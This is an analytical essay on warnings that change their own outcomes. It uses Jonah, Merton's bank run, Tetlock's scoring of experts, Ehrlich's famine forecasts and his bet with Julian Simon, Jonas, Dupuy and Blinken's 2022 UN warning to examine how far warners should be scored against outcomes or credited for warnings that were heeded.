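# Credibility and accountability of forecasters whose warnings may change the outcome

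## How a warning can change what it warns of

A forecast about people, unlike one about planets, can change the outcome, because people may hear it and act on it. If they act on a warning of disaster, the disaster may not come, and then whoever gave the warning looks wrong. A rumour can also come true because people act on it, which makes whoever started it look right. Both effects make it hard to decide how far the public should trust people who forecast epidemics, climate change or the course of artificial intelligence, and what those forecasters should be held accountable for.

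The problem is at least as old as the biblical story of Jonah, who announces in Nineveh that the city will fall in forty days. The people believe him. They fast and put on sackcloth, and the king orders them to give up their violence. God sees this and spares the city of more than 120,000 people. Jonah is furious. He complains that he knew God would show mercy, which is why he first ran away to sea instead of delivering the message, and he asks to die. His warning helped save the city by changing how its people behaved, and as a result his prediction that it would fall within forty days was false.

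The Victorian logician Venn, in *Statistics as Applied to Human Action*, treated the story of Jonah as a problem about prediction in general. He observed that publishing the Nautical Almanac has no effect on the paths of the planets, whereas publishing a prediction of human conduct almost certainly has some effect on that conduct. For Venn, the problem comes from announcing the future, not from knowing it. Jonah could have foreseen everything, including the repentance, and still had nothing true to announce, because the warning that the city would fall made the people repent, while a prediction that they would repent and live might have left them no reason to. Venn thought Jonah could avoid the problem only by making a conditional statement that covered both outcomes.

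That way out is now called a conditional forecast, a statement of what will happen if a named condition holds. A plain forecast is a claim about what will happen, often with a probability attached. A projection is the output of a model run under stated assumptions, with no claim that the assumptions will hold. A scenario is a set of such assumptions, for example a path of emissions over the century. Anyone who mistakes a projection for a forecast will blame the modeller for assumptions the modeller never vouched for. A warning is a forecast of harm, plain or conditional, addressed to people who could do something about it.

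### Self-defeating and self-fulfilling forecasts

Jonah's was a self-defeating forecast, meaning a published forecast that makes the outcome it predicts less likely because people act on it. A self-fulfilling forecast makes its outcome more likely for the same reason. The standard source for both ideas in social science is the sociologist Robert Merton, whose *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) tells a parable about the Last National Bank, which is flourishing in 1932 when a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, the queue alarms more depositors, and within two days the bank is insolvent, although it would have survived for years without the rumour.

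Merton's definition is stricter than the one above, since he requires the prophecy to be false at the start. He worried about the record such a prophecy leaves, because the prophet can cite the ruined bank as proof of having been right from the beginning. The error then perpetuates itself in what Merton called "a reign of error". He mentioned the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote, and referred readers to his 1936 paper on the unanticipated consequences of purposive social action for a general statement. The handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) lists the philosopher Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect" among the later rediscoveries.

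### A forecast that stays true once published

Venn thought that a forecaster who allowed for the public's reaction would still fail, because the final announcement would conflict with the conduct it announced. The economists Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, argued otherwise using the price of a commodity, and Herbert Simon did so the same year using election polls. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, sets out their common reasoning. Let P be the published prediction and R(P) be what happens after people hear P and react. A correct public prediction is a value P\* for which R(P\*) = P\*, which mathematicians call a fixed point. Such a prediction is called a consistent forecast, meaning that it is still correct after people have reacted to it. A theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer guarantees that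 at least one fixed point exists if the quantity is bounded and the reaction is continuous, so that a small change in the forecast never produces a jump in the outcome.

A graph shows why a published probability can match the true chance even when publishing it changes that chance. The horizontal axis is the published probability, the vertical axis is the true chance after publication, and both run from 0 to 1. The two are equal along the diagonal. The curve of true chances starts on or above the diagonal at the left edge, because no chance is below 0, and ends on or below it at the right edge, because no chance is above 1. If the curve is unbroken, it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

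Suppose a health agency publishes the probability p of a severe epidemic, and people take more care the higher the figure is, so that the true chance becomes 0.9 − 0.5p. If the agency kept silent (p = 0), the chance would be 0.9. But if it publishes 0.9, people react and the chance drops to 0.45. If it publishes 0.45 instead, people take less care and the chance is 0.675. A consistent forecast, one that matches the chance that results from publishing it, must satisfy p = 0.9 − 0.5p, which gives p = 0.6.

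The calculation was easy because the example gave the strength of the public's reaction, 0.5. A real agency would have to know that number. Palacio-Vera objects to Grunberg and Modigliani that the correct prediction depends on how much people believe the forecaster, which the forecaster may never find out. If the public half-believes the agency and the true chance is 0.9 − 0.25p, then publishing 0.6 leaves a chance of 0.75, and the consistent forecast would have been 0.72.

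The response to a forecast can also be discontinuous. Suppose a government closes schools and borders whenever the published probability reaches 0.5, which lowers the chance of the event to 0.1, and otherwise does nothing, which leaves it at 0.9. Any forecast below 0.5 is then far too low and any forecast of 0.5 or more is far too high, so no consistent forecast exists. Jonah was in a worse position because he had only two announcements to choose from, and either would have made itself false. Venn was therefore right about yes-or-no prophecies to an audience that reacts all at once, but wrong if he meant that every public forecast must make itself false.

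Later writers have narrowed the 1954 result further. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, examined the question in a general model of exchange under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it rests on a very narrow class of data. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) makes the more basic objection that Simon's theorem is the wrong tool and that what he really needs to prove is sociological. This objection has some merit, because the theorem assumes that people react smoothly and in a stable way and cannot show that they do.

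More than one forecast can also be consistent. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers choosing a road are hermits because they avoid a road where they expect a jam. Depositors in a bank run are trackers. When trackers fully believe the forecaster, a public prediction can come true even if no correct private prediction was available beforehand. The Last National Bank roughly fits this pattern. Either "the bank is sound" or "the bank will fail" would have been correct once enough depositors believed it, so a correct forecast is no evidence that the forecaster understood the bank.

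A consistent forecast may also be less useful than an inaccurate one. In the epidemic example, the chance of an epidemic is 0.6 after the consistent forecast of 0.6, but only 0.45 after an inaccurate forecast of 0.9, and 0.4 if the agency declares the epidemic certain. An agency that cared only about preventing the epidemic, and expected people to keep believing its forecasts, would have a reason to exaggerate.

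### How a good score can hide harm

Two standard measures of a forecaster's record show the conflict. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. The Brier score of a single forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. An agency that gives an epidemic a probability of 0.9 scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the epidemic comes and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not.

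Now let the agency repeat its choice over many similar epidemics. If it always publishes 0.9, severe epidemics come 45% of the time. It is badly calibrated, and its average Brier score is 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45. If it always publishes 0.6, epidemics come 60% of the time, its calibration is perfect, and its average score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. The second policy has much the better record and a third more epidemics. (Even so, the Brier score need not reward a forecaster for choosing exactly the consistent figure.)

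The harm from self-fulfilling forecasts can be harder to see, because the forecaster's record may improve as outcomes get worse. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) prove this for medical models that predict how patients will fare, in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. They consider a hospital that gives a treatment only to patients whose predicted outcome is above some threshold, as hospitals may do when a treatment is scarce or burdensome. In an example with invented numbers, two groups of equal size have so far all had the treatment, and 70% of group A and 40% of group B survive the year. A model learns these figures correctly. The hospital then reserves the treatment for patients with a predicted survival above 50%, so group B goes without it and its survival falls to 20%.

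A common test of such a model is its discrimination, which is how often it ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. In this example discrimination rises from about 0.65 to about 0.75 because the gap between the groups has widened. The model ranked the patients correctly, but its use led to twenty more deaths in every hundred patients of group B. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show more generally that discrimination stays the same or improves after deployment if the old policy treated all patients alike and the treatment never makes anyone's prospects worse. This holds even where the new policy takes an effective treatment away.

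Calibration is a better alarm here, since the model predicted 40% survival for group B and only 20% survived. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model fits the historical data perfectly and is still calibrated after the hospital begins to use it, then either the treatment policy did not change, or it changed only for patients to whom the treatment makes no difference. Such a model was useless for decisions. A model that saves lives will lose its calibration just as a harmful one will, so the hospital has to check whether more or fewer patients survived than predicted. Refitting the model to the new data may remove that evidence. The model will then predict 20% for group B, the hospital will go on withholding the treatment, and 20% will survive. The model will be perfectly calibrated even though its use continues to harm patients.

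Mayli M., in *Why all self-fulfilling prophecies matter*, describes Chris, a coma patient whose brain tests point to a poor outcome. His doctors therefore withdraw life support, and he dies. He might have died anyway, or the test might have been wrong and he would have recovered, but his death matches the prognosis either way. Doctors normally improve a test by comparing its predictions with what happened to the patients, but when they withdraw life support because of the test, that comparison can't show whether the test was wrong.

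### Credibility, accountability and the quiet outcome

Credibility is how far an audience believes a forecaster's next statement. Accountability is the set of institutional arrangements that make a forecaster answer for a forecast and bear consequences for it. A forecaster can have one without the other. The people of Nineveh believed Jonah, but he answered to nobody there, while an agency that has to publish its Brier scores every year is accountable even if the public ignores it. Credibility affects the outcome directly, while accountability does so only indirectly. If people only half believe the health agency next time because the disaster it warned of never came, the same forecast of 0.9 will lower the chance of disaster only to 0.675, where it once lowered it to 0.45.

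Whether they ought to punish it depends on what would have happened if the agency had given no warning or nobody had acted on it. There are four possibilities. The last column of the table assumes that the action works and does not itself cause the kind of harm that ruined Merton's bank.

| Would the harm have come if nobody had acted? | Did people act? | What the case is | What everyone sees |
|---|---|---|---|
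| Yes | Yes | Averted harm | Quiet |
| Yes | No | Ignored warning | Disaster |
| No | Yes | False alarm, heeded | Quiet |
| No | No | False alarm, ignored | Quiet |

Three of the four cases look the same from outside because the predicted harm does not occur. It is usually possible to find out whether people acted, so the hard part is telling averted harm from a false alarm that people heeded. The two call for opposite judgments of the forecaster.

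Whether someone credits the warning for a quiet year depends heavily on what they already believed. Suppose the agency published a 0.9 chance of an epidemic and none occurred. One person accepts the agency's figures, a chance of 0.9 without any response and 0.45 with it. On those figures, 55 years in 100 would be quiet, and in 45 of those 55 the response averted an epidemic, so the warning is 82% likely to have prevented one. A sceptic thinks the chance was only ever 0.2 and that the response halved it. On that view, 90 years in 100 would be quiet, and the response averted an epidemic in only 10 of those 90, or 11%. The quiet year is some evidence for the sceptic, who gave it a probability of 0.9, against 0.55 on the agency's figures, a ratio of about 1.6 to 1. If nobody had acted, the same quiet year would have favoured the sceptic by 0.8 to 0.1, or eight to one.

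## The case for scoring warnings against what happened

A quiet year can follow a warning that worked or a warning that was wrong. One way to deal with this is to stop guessing which it was and to score every warning against what happened. A forecaster who gave a famine a 90% chance gets a bad score if no famine comes, and has to produce evidence before anyone sets that score aside. The argument for this policy has three premises:

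- Forecasters whom nobody scores do not find out when they are wrong, so they do not improve.
- An audience without a record of past forecasts cannot tell a skilled forecaster from a confident one.
- Every failed prophet can say "my warning prevented it", so an audience that accepts this without evidence will never catch one.

Much of the evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who reported a study lasting almost twenty years in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

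### How Tetlock scored the experts

Tetlock's volunteers were journalists, economists, intelligence analysts and others who commented on politics and economics for a living. As Collins describes in *Expert Political judgment*, each expert rated how likely three possible outcomes of a question were, from 0 to 10, and the three ratings had to add up to 10. For example, the outcomes might be that a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election.

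Accounts of the study differ on the number of predictions. One quoted by ayjay (2010) gives 82,361 predictions from 284 experts, while Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* gives about 28,000 from some 280. The larger figure probably counts each of the three ratings separately, since a third of it is about 27,500.

As a group, the experts did about as well as chance. According to the blog Slate Star Codex, Tetlock found a small number who did a little better, and he explained the difference with a fable in which the fox knows many things and the hedgehog knows one big thing. Hedgehogs work from a single idea, for example that government intervention is always bad. Foxes draw on several ideas and qualify their predictions more, and they forecast better. But the media preferred to ask hedgehogs, who sounded more decisive, according to a summary of Tetlock's book by the investment research firm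 CXO Advisory.

This is good evidence that confidence is a poor guide to skill, but weaker evidence that scoring makes forecasters better, because the main comparison was between one kind of expert and another. A later forecasting tournament bears more directly on improvement. In an interview with Edge (2015), Tetlock credited his teams' results to the choice of forecasters, teamwork, training, and an algorithm that combined individual forecasts and pushed the result closer to 0 or 1. He did not list scoring, but he needed scores to identify the best forecasters and to check whether the training worked.

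### Four excuses and when to accept them

Many of the experts whose forecasts failed did not accept that they had been wrong. Tetlock listed their excuses, and someone who issues warnings can use all of them.

The excuse that matters most to forecasters who warn of a disaster is that it would have happened if people had not acted. This excuse is fair if the forecaster stated that condition in advance and outsiders can check whether it held. It is not fair if the only condition was "all else equal", because, as *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) points out, all else is never equal outside a laboratory. The same paper objects to the phrase "might happen", which can mean a 10% chance or a 90% chance. Nobody can score a warning that disaster might come unless society changes course.

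Other experts said that the event almost happened. An engineer who warned that a dam would burst can fairly say this if inspectors find the dam cracked most of the way through. But a forecaster who says this has to give rivals the same credit. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, reports that the experts asked for credit for their own near misses, but almost none gave it to people who had predicted some other event that failed to occur.

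A forecaster can fairly say that only her timing was off, within limits that can be worked out from her original probabilities. Suppose she gave a disaster a 50% chance of happening by 2030 and an 80% chance by 2040. If 2030 passes without it, 30 of the remaining 50 percentage points fall in the next decade, so her probability for 2040 should now be 60%. She can fairly keep warning at that figure, but without new evidence she cannot stay at 80% or postpone both dates by ten years, because either would ignore the evidence from the years that passed without a disaster.

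Finally, some experts said that they had made the right mistake, since it is better to be safe than sorry. They can be right. If a precaution costs $1 million and prevents a loss of $20 million that has a 10% chance of happening, nine alarms in ten will be false, but the precautions will still save twice what they cost. This justifies advising people to act, but not telling the public that the chance was 90%. Tetlock also tried adjusting his scores to allow for near misses and right mistakes, and according to Collins none of the adjustments closed the gap between the hedgehogs and the foxes.

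### The famines that Paul Ehrlich forecast

Critics of environmental warnings often cite the biologist Paul Ehrlich (1932–2026). *The Population Bomb* (Ehrlich, 1968) begins with the sentence "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." In the 1971 revised edition, he forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s and 1980s, including at least ten million every year of the 1970s.

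The mass starvation Ehrlich predicted did not happen. The World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality* puts famine deaths from 1970 to 2022 at fewer than nine million, whereas Ehrlich's minimum for the 1970s alone was 100 million. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the foundation concentrates on famines that killed more than 100,000 people, and Ehrlich may have meant to include deaths from everyday hunger. But the world's death rate also fell, although he had written that nothing could prevent it from rising substantially.

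According to the science site OpenMind, Ehrlich repeatedly said afterwards that the book contained scenarios, not predictions. He told the site that the famines were averted with the help of slower population growth, new technology and the Green Revolution, which brought high-yielding crops to poor countries. In effect, he was saying that the condition of his forecast never held.

Paul Ehrlich cannot take credit for prompting a response that prevented the famines he forecast for the 1970s and 1980s, because he wrote in *The Population Bomb* that they would come "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". He did allow that growing more food could save many lives, but called this only a "stay of execution" unless population control went with it.

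The population figures also count against Ehrlich. OpenMind gives the growth rate of world population as 2.09% in 1968 and 1.05% in 2020. If growth slowed at an even pace between those years, the world had about 1.5% fewer people in 1980 than it would have had at the 1968 rate, and about 5% fewer in 1990. Without the slowdown, each person would have had slightly less food, but not so little as to cause mass starvation. Ehrlich's warning can have caused only part of the slowdown. Something else, most likely better harvests, must be the main reason the famines did not happen.

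Ehrlich's defenders have used other excuses from Tetlock's catalogue. Population Connection, a group that campaigns on population growth, argues that nobody could have foreseen the rise in crop yields and that the book drew attention to neglected problems. According to a hostile article by the Genetic Literacy Project, the *New York Times* obituary called his forecasts "premature", which is Tetlock's excuse about timing.

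Whether Ehrlich made the right mistake depends on how much harm the precautions did. Dorling (2026), in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, credits *The Population Bomb* with helping to make contraception more widely available and to advance women's right to control their fertility, but also holds that the Ehrlichs' work encouraged mass sterilisation programmes in India and the one-child policy in China. It is hard to establish how much one book contributed to either policy. Still, caution is a poor defence of a false alarm if the precautions included forced sterilisation.

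Ehrlich conceded little. Null (2015), in *What Paul Ehrlich Missed (and Still Does)*, quotes him as saying that his language had not been too apocalyptic and that he would use even stronger language today. He had already lost a very public bet without changing his mind, which weakens the argument supporters of scoring could make that he conceded little because he answered to nobody. Scoring may therefore help the audience more than the forecaster.

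### The wager with Julian Simon

The bet was with the economist Julian Simon, who thought population growth would make raw materials cheaper in the long run. When prices rise, he argued, people use less, look for new supplies, invent substitutes and recycle. Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy describe the terms in Human Progress' *Luck or insight*. Ehrlich was to choose $1,000 worth of raw materials and any period longer than a year. If their price after inflation rose, Simon would pay him the difference, and if it fell, Ehrlich would pay Simon.

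With two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, Ehrlich chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten and a period of ten years, starting in the autumn of 1980. By 1990 the price of the basket had fallen by 36% after inflation, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. (That is more than 36% of $1,000, presumably because they settled in 1990 dollars, when it took about $1,600 to buy what $1,000 had bought in 1980.)

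Simon was lucky with the dates. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill*, replayed the bet for all 98 ten-year periods from 1900 to 2007. They found that Ehrlich would have won 61.2% of the bets, with an average return of 10.5% across all 98. The decade that began in 1980 was one of the fifteen worst for Ehrlich.

Pooley and Tupy replied on Human Progress by instead measuring how many hours a blue-collar worker had to work to buy the metals. With data up to 2019, Simon wins 54.2% of the time on that measure. He wins 69.9% of the time if they also exclude the years when the United States was at war, which they justify by a clause in the contract that would have cancelled the bet in wartime. Hours of work are a reasonable measure of how affordable metals have become, but Simon and Ehrlich bet on prices after inflation, so the count by Kiel and colleagues is closer to the real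 contract. Neither percentage is very solid, because consecutive periods share nine of their ten years and the 98 periods contain only about ten separate decades.

The result of the bet is therefore weak evidence about who understood resources better, and even weaker evidence about famine. Metal prices also depend on recessions, cartels and speculation, as Kiel and colleagues point out. Ehrlich also didn't have to be certain to accept the terms. Because the loser paid the difference in price, the bet was attractive to anyone who expected prices to rise on average. But he had forecast famine as a certainty, and that forecast would have failed even if copper had doubled in price.

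A second wager never took place because the two sides could not agree on what to measure. Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered to bet on fifteen trends they expected to worsen between 1994 and 2004. Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and the Bet* (2026) lists carbon dioxide, temperature, the number of species and the gap between rich and poor among them, and reports that Simon declined because he thought the trends had too little to do with human welfare.

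Ehrlich and Schneider would have won some of these bets almost automatically. Bet On It's *Truth Serum* quotes a later appraisal that awards them the bet on fertile cropland, because a growing population leaves less land for each person. Warners can build a good record by choosing questions like that one, and sceptics can protect theirs by being selective about which bets they accept. A fair test needs somebody else to choose the questions, as Tetlock did for his experts.

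### Forty-eight expired predictions

Ehrlich is one man, and critics may have picked him because he was so wrong. Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse now*, looked at a larger group of forecasts, all about climate catastrophe. According to Michie's (2021) summary, *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts*, they collected 79 predictions going back to the first Earth Day in 1970. The dates of 48 had passed by the end of 2020, and all 48 predictions were wrong. Fischbeck objected partly to the failures and partly to how many of the forecasters had never admitted any uncertainty about the date.

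Rode and Fischbeck also found that apocalyptic forecasts get less exposure online if they mention uncertainty. Scientists mention it far more often than other people do, so the forecasts that reach the public come disproportionately from people who are less qualified and more certain. Tetlock's hedgehogs also got more media attention.

Forty-eight failures out of forty-eight is a terrible record, but a correct forecast of the end of civilisation might leave nobody to score it. Rode and Fischbeck similarly write that people observe apocalyptic forecasts only in their failure. Such forecasts would show a perfect record of failure however well founded they were. Forecasters who predict a drowned city or a failed harvest cannot use this excuse, because plenty of people would be there to confirm that they were right. The total is also limited evidence about the next forecast. Palladium's *The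 Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, which traces a century of failed predictions that technology would destroy civilisation, still allows that each one has its own reasoning and should be judged separately.

### What one outcome can show

Defenders of scoring can argue that many outcomes together can be evidence against a forecaster, even though a single disaster that fails to occur cannot show that a 70% forecast was wrong. Suppose a forecaster gives ten unrelated disasters a 30% chance each and none of them happens. If the figures were right, the chance of this was 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3%, so the audience has good reason to doubt the forecaster.

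The reply works less well for unlikely disasters. If the forecaster had given each disaster a 5% chance, about seventy would have to fail to happen to create the same doubt, and hardly anyone warns of seventy separate catastrophes. Outcome scoring is therefore useful for identifying people who are certain and wrong. One outcome was enough to show that Ehrlich was wrong, because he attached no probability to his famines and allowed for no exceptions. Outcome scoring provides little evidence about someone who repeatedly warns of a 5% chance of catastrophe.

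To get round this, Rode and Fischbeck suggest that climate scientists make frequent, smaller forecasts about the near future, with the uncertainty stated, so that the public can learn how accurate each forecaster is before it has to decide about the big predictions. This would produce a track record much faster. But it assumes that skill at forecasting next year's temperatures carries over to forecasting a catastrophe decades away, and it may not.

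### The warner whom people believe

A more serious objection is that outcome scoring penalises warners for being believed. With usable information about the attacks of September 11, 2001, an intelligence agency would presumably have stopped them, and its record would show a forecast of attacks that never came. The health agency in the earlier epidemic example has the same problem. Its 90% forecast gets an average Brier score of 0.45 when people respond to it. If everyone ignored it, epidemics would come 90% of the time and the score would improve to 0.09.

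Defenders of scoring can answer that the agency should have allowed for the public's response and published the consistent forecast of 60%. That forecast would improve the agency's score but lead to more epidemics.

A better answer is to score forecasters on questions where their forecasts cannot affect the outcome. Tetlock's experts were anonymous and gave their answers to a researcher, so their forecasts did not influence the events they predicted. Someone who issues public warnings could build a record on such private questions, and the public could use it to decide how seriously to take the warnings.

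Supporters of scoring can also allow exceptions when the warner supplies evidence that a response averted the harm. Before the outcome is known, a warner can state who would have to act, what they would have to do and by when, and how much that would reduce the harm. Ehrlich's case shows that outsiders can check a claim of this kind, since his own words and the population figures were enough to reject most of his. If the evidence is missing, supporters count the warning as a false alarm. The number of good forecasters this wrongly discredits depends on how often a response averts the harm without leaving proof.

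## The case for crediting warnings that were heeded

If an audience scores every warning against what happened, a forecaster who helped avert a disaster gets the same bad mark as one who warned of a disaster that was never going to happen. The philosopher Hans Jonas wrote in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979 in German, 1984 in English) that people prophesy doom in order to prevent it, so it is unjust to mock the "alarmists" later because things turned out better than they said. "To have been wrong may have been their merit," he added. Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* summarizes his position as saying that prediction has a practical purpose, not a theoretical one. On this view, a forecaster whose warning helps prevent a disaster has succeeded, like someone whose shout stops a pedestrian from stepping in front of a bus.

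Jonas's qualifier "may have been" matters because some alarmists are wrong. His defence applies only to those whose warnings did some good, and he still needs a way to identify them.

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy quotes Jonas's remark in setting out his own theory of warnings, "enlightened doomsaying". In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, he observes that the prophet of doom loses either way. If the catastrophe comes, nobody thanks him, and some people may accuse him of causing it. If it does not come, people ridicule him, and nobody considers that they may have escaped because they listened. Dupuy argues that, on the ordinary view of time, the prophet described what would have happened without preventive measures, which is not strictly a prediction. Radio traffic reports are an everyday example, because they tell drivers about congested routes partly to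 keep them away.

Dupuy is not satisfied with this defence because he thinks such warnings fail to move people, who can know that a disaster is coming without believing it. He illustrates the problem with a parable by the philosopher Günther Anders. Noah is tired of announcing a flood that nobody takes seriously, so he dresses in mourning and walks into the city. A crowd asks him who has died. He answers that they have, and that it happened tomorrow. That evening a carpenter comes to help him build the ark, "so that it may become false".

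*Diabolical Diagramming* (2022), a philosophical paper on Dupuy, traces his diagnosis to the common picture of time as a branching tree, in which people can always hope that they are on a branch without the catastrophe. Dupuy wants them to think of the future as fixed. In a simplified version of his theory, the catastrophe will certainly come one day, but people can keep postponing it. He requires such a picture to be consistent and useful, but not necessarily true.

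The economist Alex Tabarrok came to a similar complaint by studying politics, and he calls it the prophet's paradox. Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet’s Paradox*, an extract from his 2025 paper on pandemic preparation, defines it: "the more the prophet is believed beforehand, the less they are credited afterward." Tabarrok writes that the captain of the Titanic is blamed for hitting the iceberg but would have received little credit for missing it. One critic of the paper unwittingly gave another example by citing the warnings about the ozone layer as exaggerated, although governments had responded to them with a treaty.

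### How much trust a quiet outcome should cost

An audience can calculate how far to change its mind about a warner after it acts on a warning and no harm follows. Suppose the audience thinks a stranger is equally likely to be a reliable warner or an alarmist. If nobody acted, harm would follow 80% of a reliable warner's warnings and 10% of an alarmist's. Action prevents 90% of the harm that would otherwise occur.

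If people act, the harm comes after only 8% of a reliable warner's warnings and 1% of an alarmist's. Quiet outcomes therefore follow 92% and 99% of their warnings. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the stranger is reliable, given a quiet outcome, is

0.5 × 0.92 / (0.5 × 0.92 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 0.48.

Trust should fall from 50% to about 48%. But suppose the audience forgets that anyone acted. It will then compare the 20% of quiet outcomes that a reliable warner would have had without action with the alarmist's 90%:

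0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.18.

A forgetful audience cuts its trust by 32 points, to about 18%, when the evidence justifies a cut of only two points. Jonas complained of this injustice, and on these figures he was right about its size.

The same calculation counts against warners who want to claim a quiet outcome as a success, because the audience's trust falls from 50% to 48%. Quiet outcomes are slightly more common after an alarmist's warnings, so they can never raise trust. The table shows the audience's trust after each possible outcome, from a starting level of 50%.

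| | People acted | Nobody acted |
|---|---|---|
| The harm came | 89% | 89% |
| The outcome was quiet | 48% | 18% |

If the disaster happens, trust in the warner rises by the same amount whether or not people acted, because action reduces the chance of disaster in the same proportion for both warners. A warner can therefore gain credibility only when the disaster happens. Even a perfectly fair audience would have no reason to trust a warner more after a warning that worked, so Tabarrok's paradox does not depend entirely on audiences being ungrateful or forgetful.

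Jonas was writing about merit, though, which is different from credibility. On the figures above, there is a 42% chance that the action averted a disaster. The audience may owe the stranger a great deal and still have no more reason to believe the next warning than it had to believe this one.

These results also depend on how well the action works. If it prevents only half of the harm, trust should fall to 39%, and if it prevents only a tenth, trust should fall to 24%. So even a fair audience has reason to ask for the evidence that supporters of scoring demand.

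### Blinken at the Security Council

On 17 February 2022 the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, told the United Nations Security Council that Russia was preparing to attack Ukraine within days (Rev, *Sec of State Antony Blinken Addresses Russia-Ukraine Crisis UN Speech Transcript*, 2022). He said Russia had more than 150,000 troops around Ukraine's borders and would invent a pretext, perhaps a staged drone strike or a faked mass grave, then hold theatrical emergency meetings. Missiles, cyber attacks and tanks would follow, he said, and Kyiv would be among the targets.

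Blinken said he was publishing all this in the hope of persuading Russia to choose a different path. If Russia did not invade, he said, his government would be relieved to have been wrong and would "gladly accept any criticism". But his audience remembered an earlier American warning. The Christian Science Monitor's *Not to start a war but to prevent one* (2022) recalled that his predecessor Colin Powell had told the UN in 2003 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, which American troops never found.

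Russia invaded a week later, so Blinken's forecast was right, but his warning had not prevented the invasion. If the troops had gone home, the credit he deserved would have depended on whether Russia had meant to invade. He said he would be relieved that Russia had "changed course", which assumes that it had. The Russian government would have replied that it had never intended to, and a withdrawal would have been consistent with either account.

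His list of steps was more useful for settling this than his offer to accept criticism, which would not have helped because an alarmist could make the same offer. If Russia had staged a pretext of the kind he described and then held back, outsiders would have had some evidence that the plan was real. Outsiders cannot check a warning in this way if it describes only the final disaster.

### Judging the warner beforehand

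An audience learns so little about a warner from a heeded warning that it mostly keeps the opinion it already held. In the example, an audience that began with 90% trust should end with 89%, and one that began with 10% should end with 9%. How people form their first opinion therefore matters a great deal.

Donella Meadows, an environmental scientist who co-wrote *The Limits to Growth*, took up this problem a year before the millennium. Friends of hers feared the Y2K bug, a fault that might make computers fail at the start of 2000, and were angry that she was only "medium-worried". She understood them because she was extremely worried about global warming and wanted other people to be too.

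Meadows (1998) compared warners to characters in old stories. Chicken Little became hysterical over nothing. The boy who cried wolf didn't know where the wolf was, but there was one, and Meadows concluded that a warner who was wrong last time may be right next time. Cassandra was always right and never believed. Meadows thought that Y2K and climate campaigners both felt like Cassandra, while the extremists in both movements sounded like Chicken Little. She partly blamed the media, which ignored early warnings until the warners raised their voices, and then amplified the alarm.

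She advised readers to discount the extremists and listen to quieter people with direct knowledge. On Y2K she believed the programmers who worked on the code, and on climate she believed climatologists over economists and coal companies. She also told readers to look for hidden motives and to take special care over problems that develop slowly and are slow to reverse.

These tests are sensible, and anyone can apply them before the outcome is known, but they can conflict. Understanding the Y2K bug made programmers' warnings more credible, but the same programmers could earn money by fixing it. Tetlock's results are another reason for caution, because his experts also knew their subjects and still forecast about as well as chance. The comparison is limited, since climatologists can use physical laws that political commentators lack, but a warner's expertise is not the same as a record of good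 forecasts.

### An excuse for every failure

Supporters of scoring worry that every forecaster whose warning doesn't come true will claim that it was heeded. Such forecasters can nearly always point to some action, such as a government meeting, a change in people's habits, or a new law.

Dupuy's fixed future makes this problem worse. If a catastrophe is certain but has no date, every year without it counts as a postponement, and no year can count against the forecast. Nineveh's survival would not have discredited Jonah, because the city would still be due to fall. Treating the future this way may keep people vigilant, but it doesn't help them decide which forecasters to believe.

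Some sellers make a living from claims their customers cannot test. *Capital Markets and Oracles* (Levmore, 2026) gives the example of test-preparation companies, which warn college applicants that they will do poorly on entrance exams without a costly course. Students who take the course and do well cannot tell how well they would have done without it, and the industry survives although there is little evidence that the courses help much.

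The numerical version of the view is stricter than the slogan, because each heeded warning with a quiet outcome lowers trust a little and the losses add up. After ten in a row, trust in the stranger should fall from 50% to about 32%. After about twenty, it should be near 19%, roughly where a single ignored warning would have left it. Having been heeded therefore eventually stops protecting a warner's credibility, although for someone who warns once a decade this would take much longer than a lifetime.

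### A reason to exaggerate

Crediting heeded warnings also gives people with a weak case a reason to frighten their audience. In the example, an alarmist's credibility falls to 18% if everyone ignores the warning, but only to 48% if the warning frightens the audience into acting.

Exaggeration can also have more honourable motives. Unfolding Atlas' *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests that climate scientists often sound more alarming in the popular media than in their papers because they fear that a forecast that allowed for society's response would weaken that response.

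Stephen Schneider, who later joined Ehrlich in offering Simon the second bet, called this sort of conflict a "double ethical bind". He wrote *The Greenhouse Effect and the U.S. Summer of 1988* (Schneider, 1988) after a hot, dry summer that American television had linked to the greenhouse effect with very little science. He was pleased that the public had finally noticed the problem, but he feared that climate scientists would lose some of their credibility if the next summer was cold and wet. As scientists, they felt bound to state every doubt, but they also wanted to prevent harm, and a twenty-second television spot that might reach 50 million people left no time for doubts.

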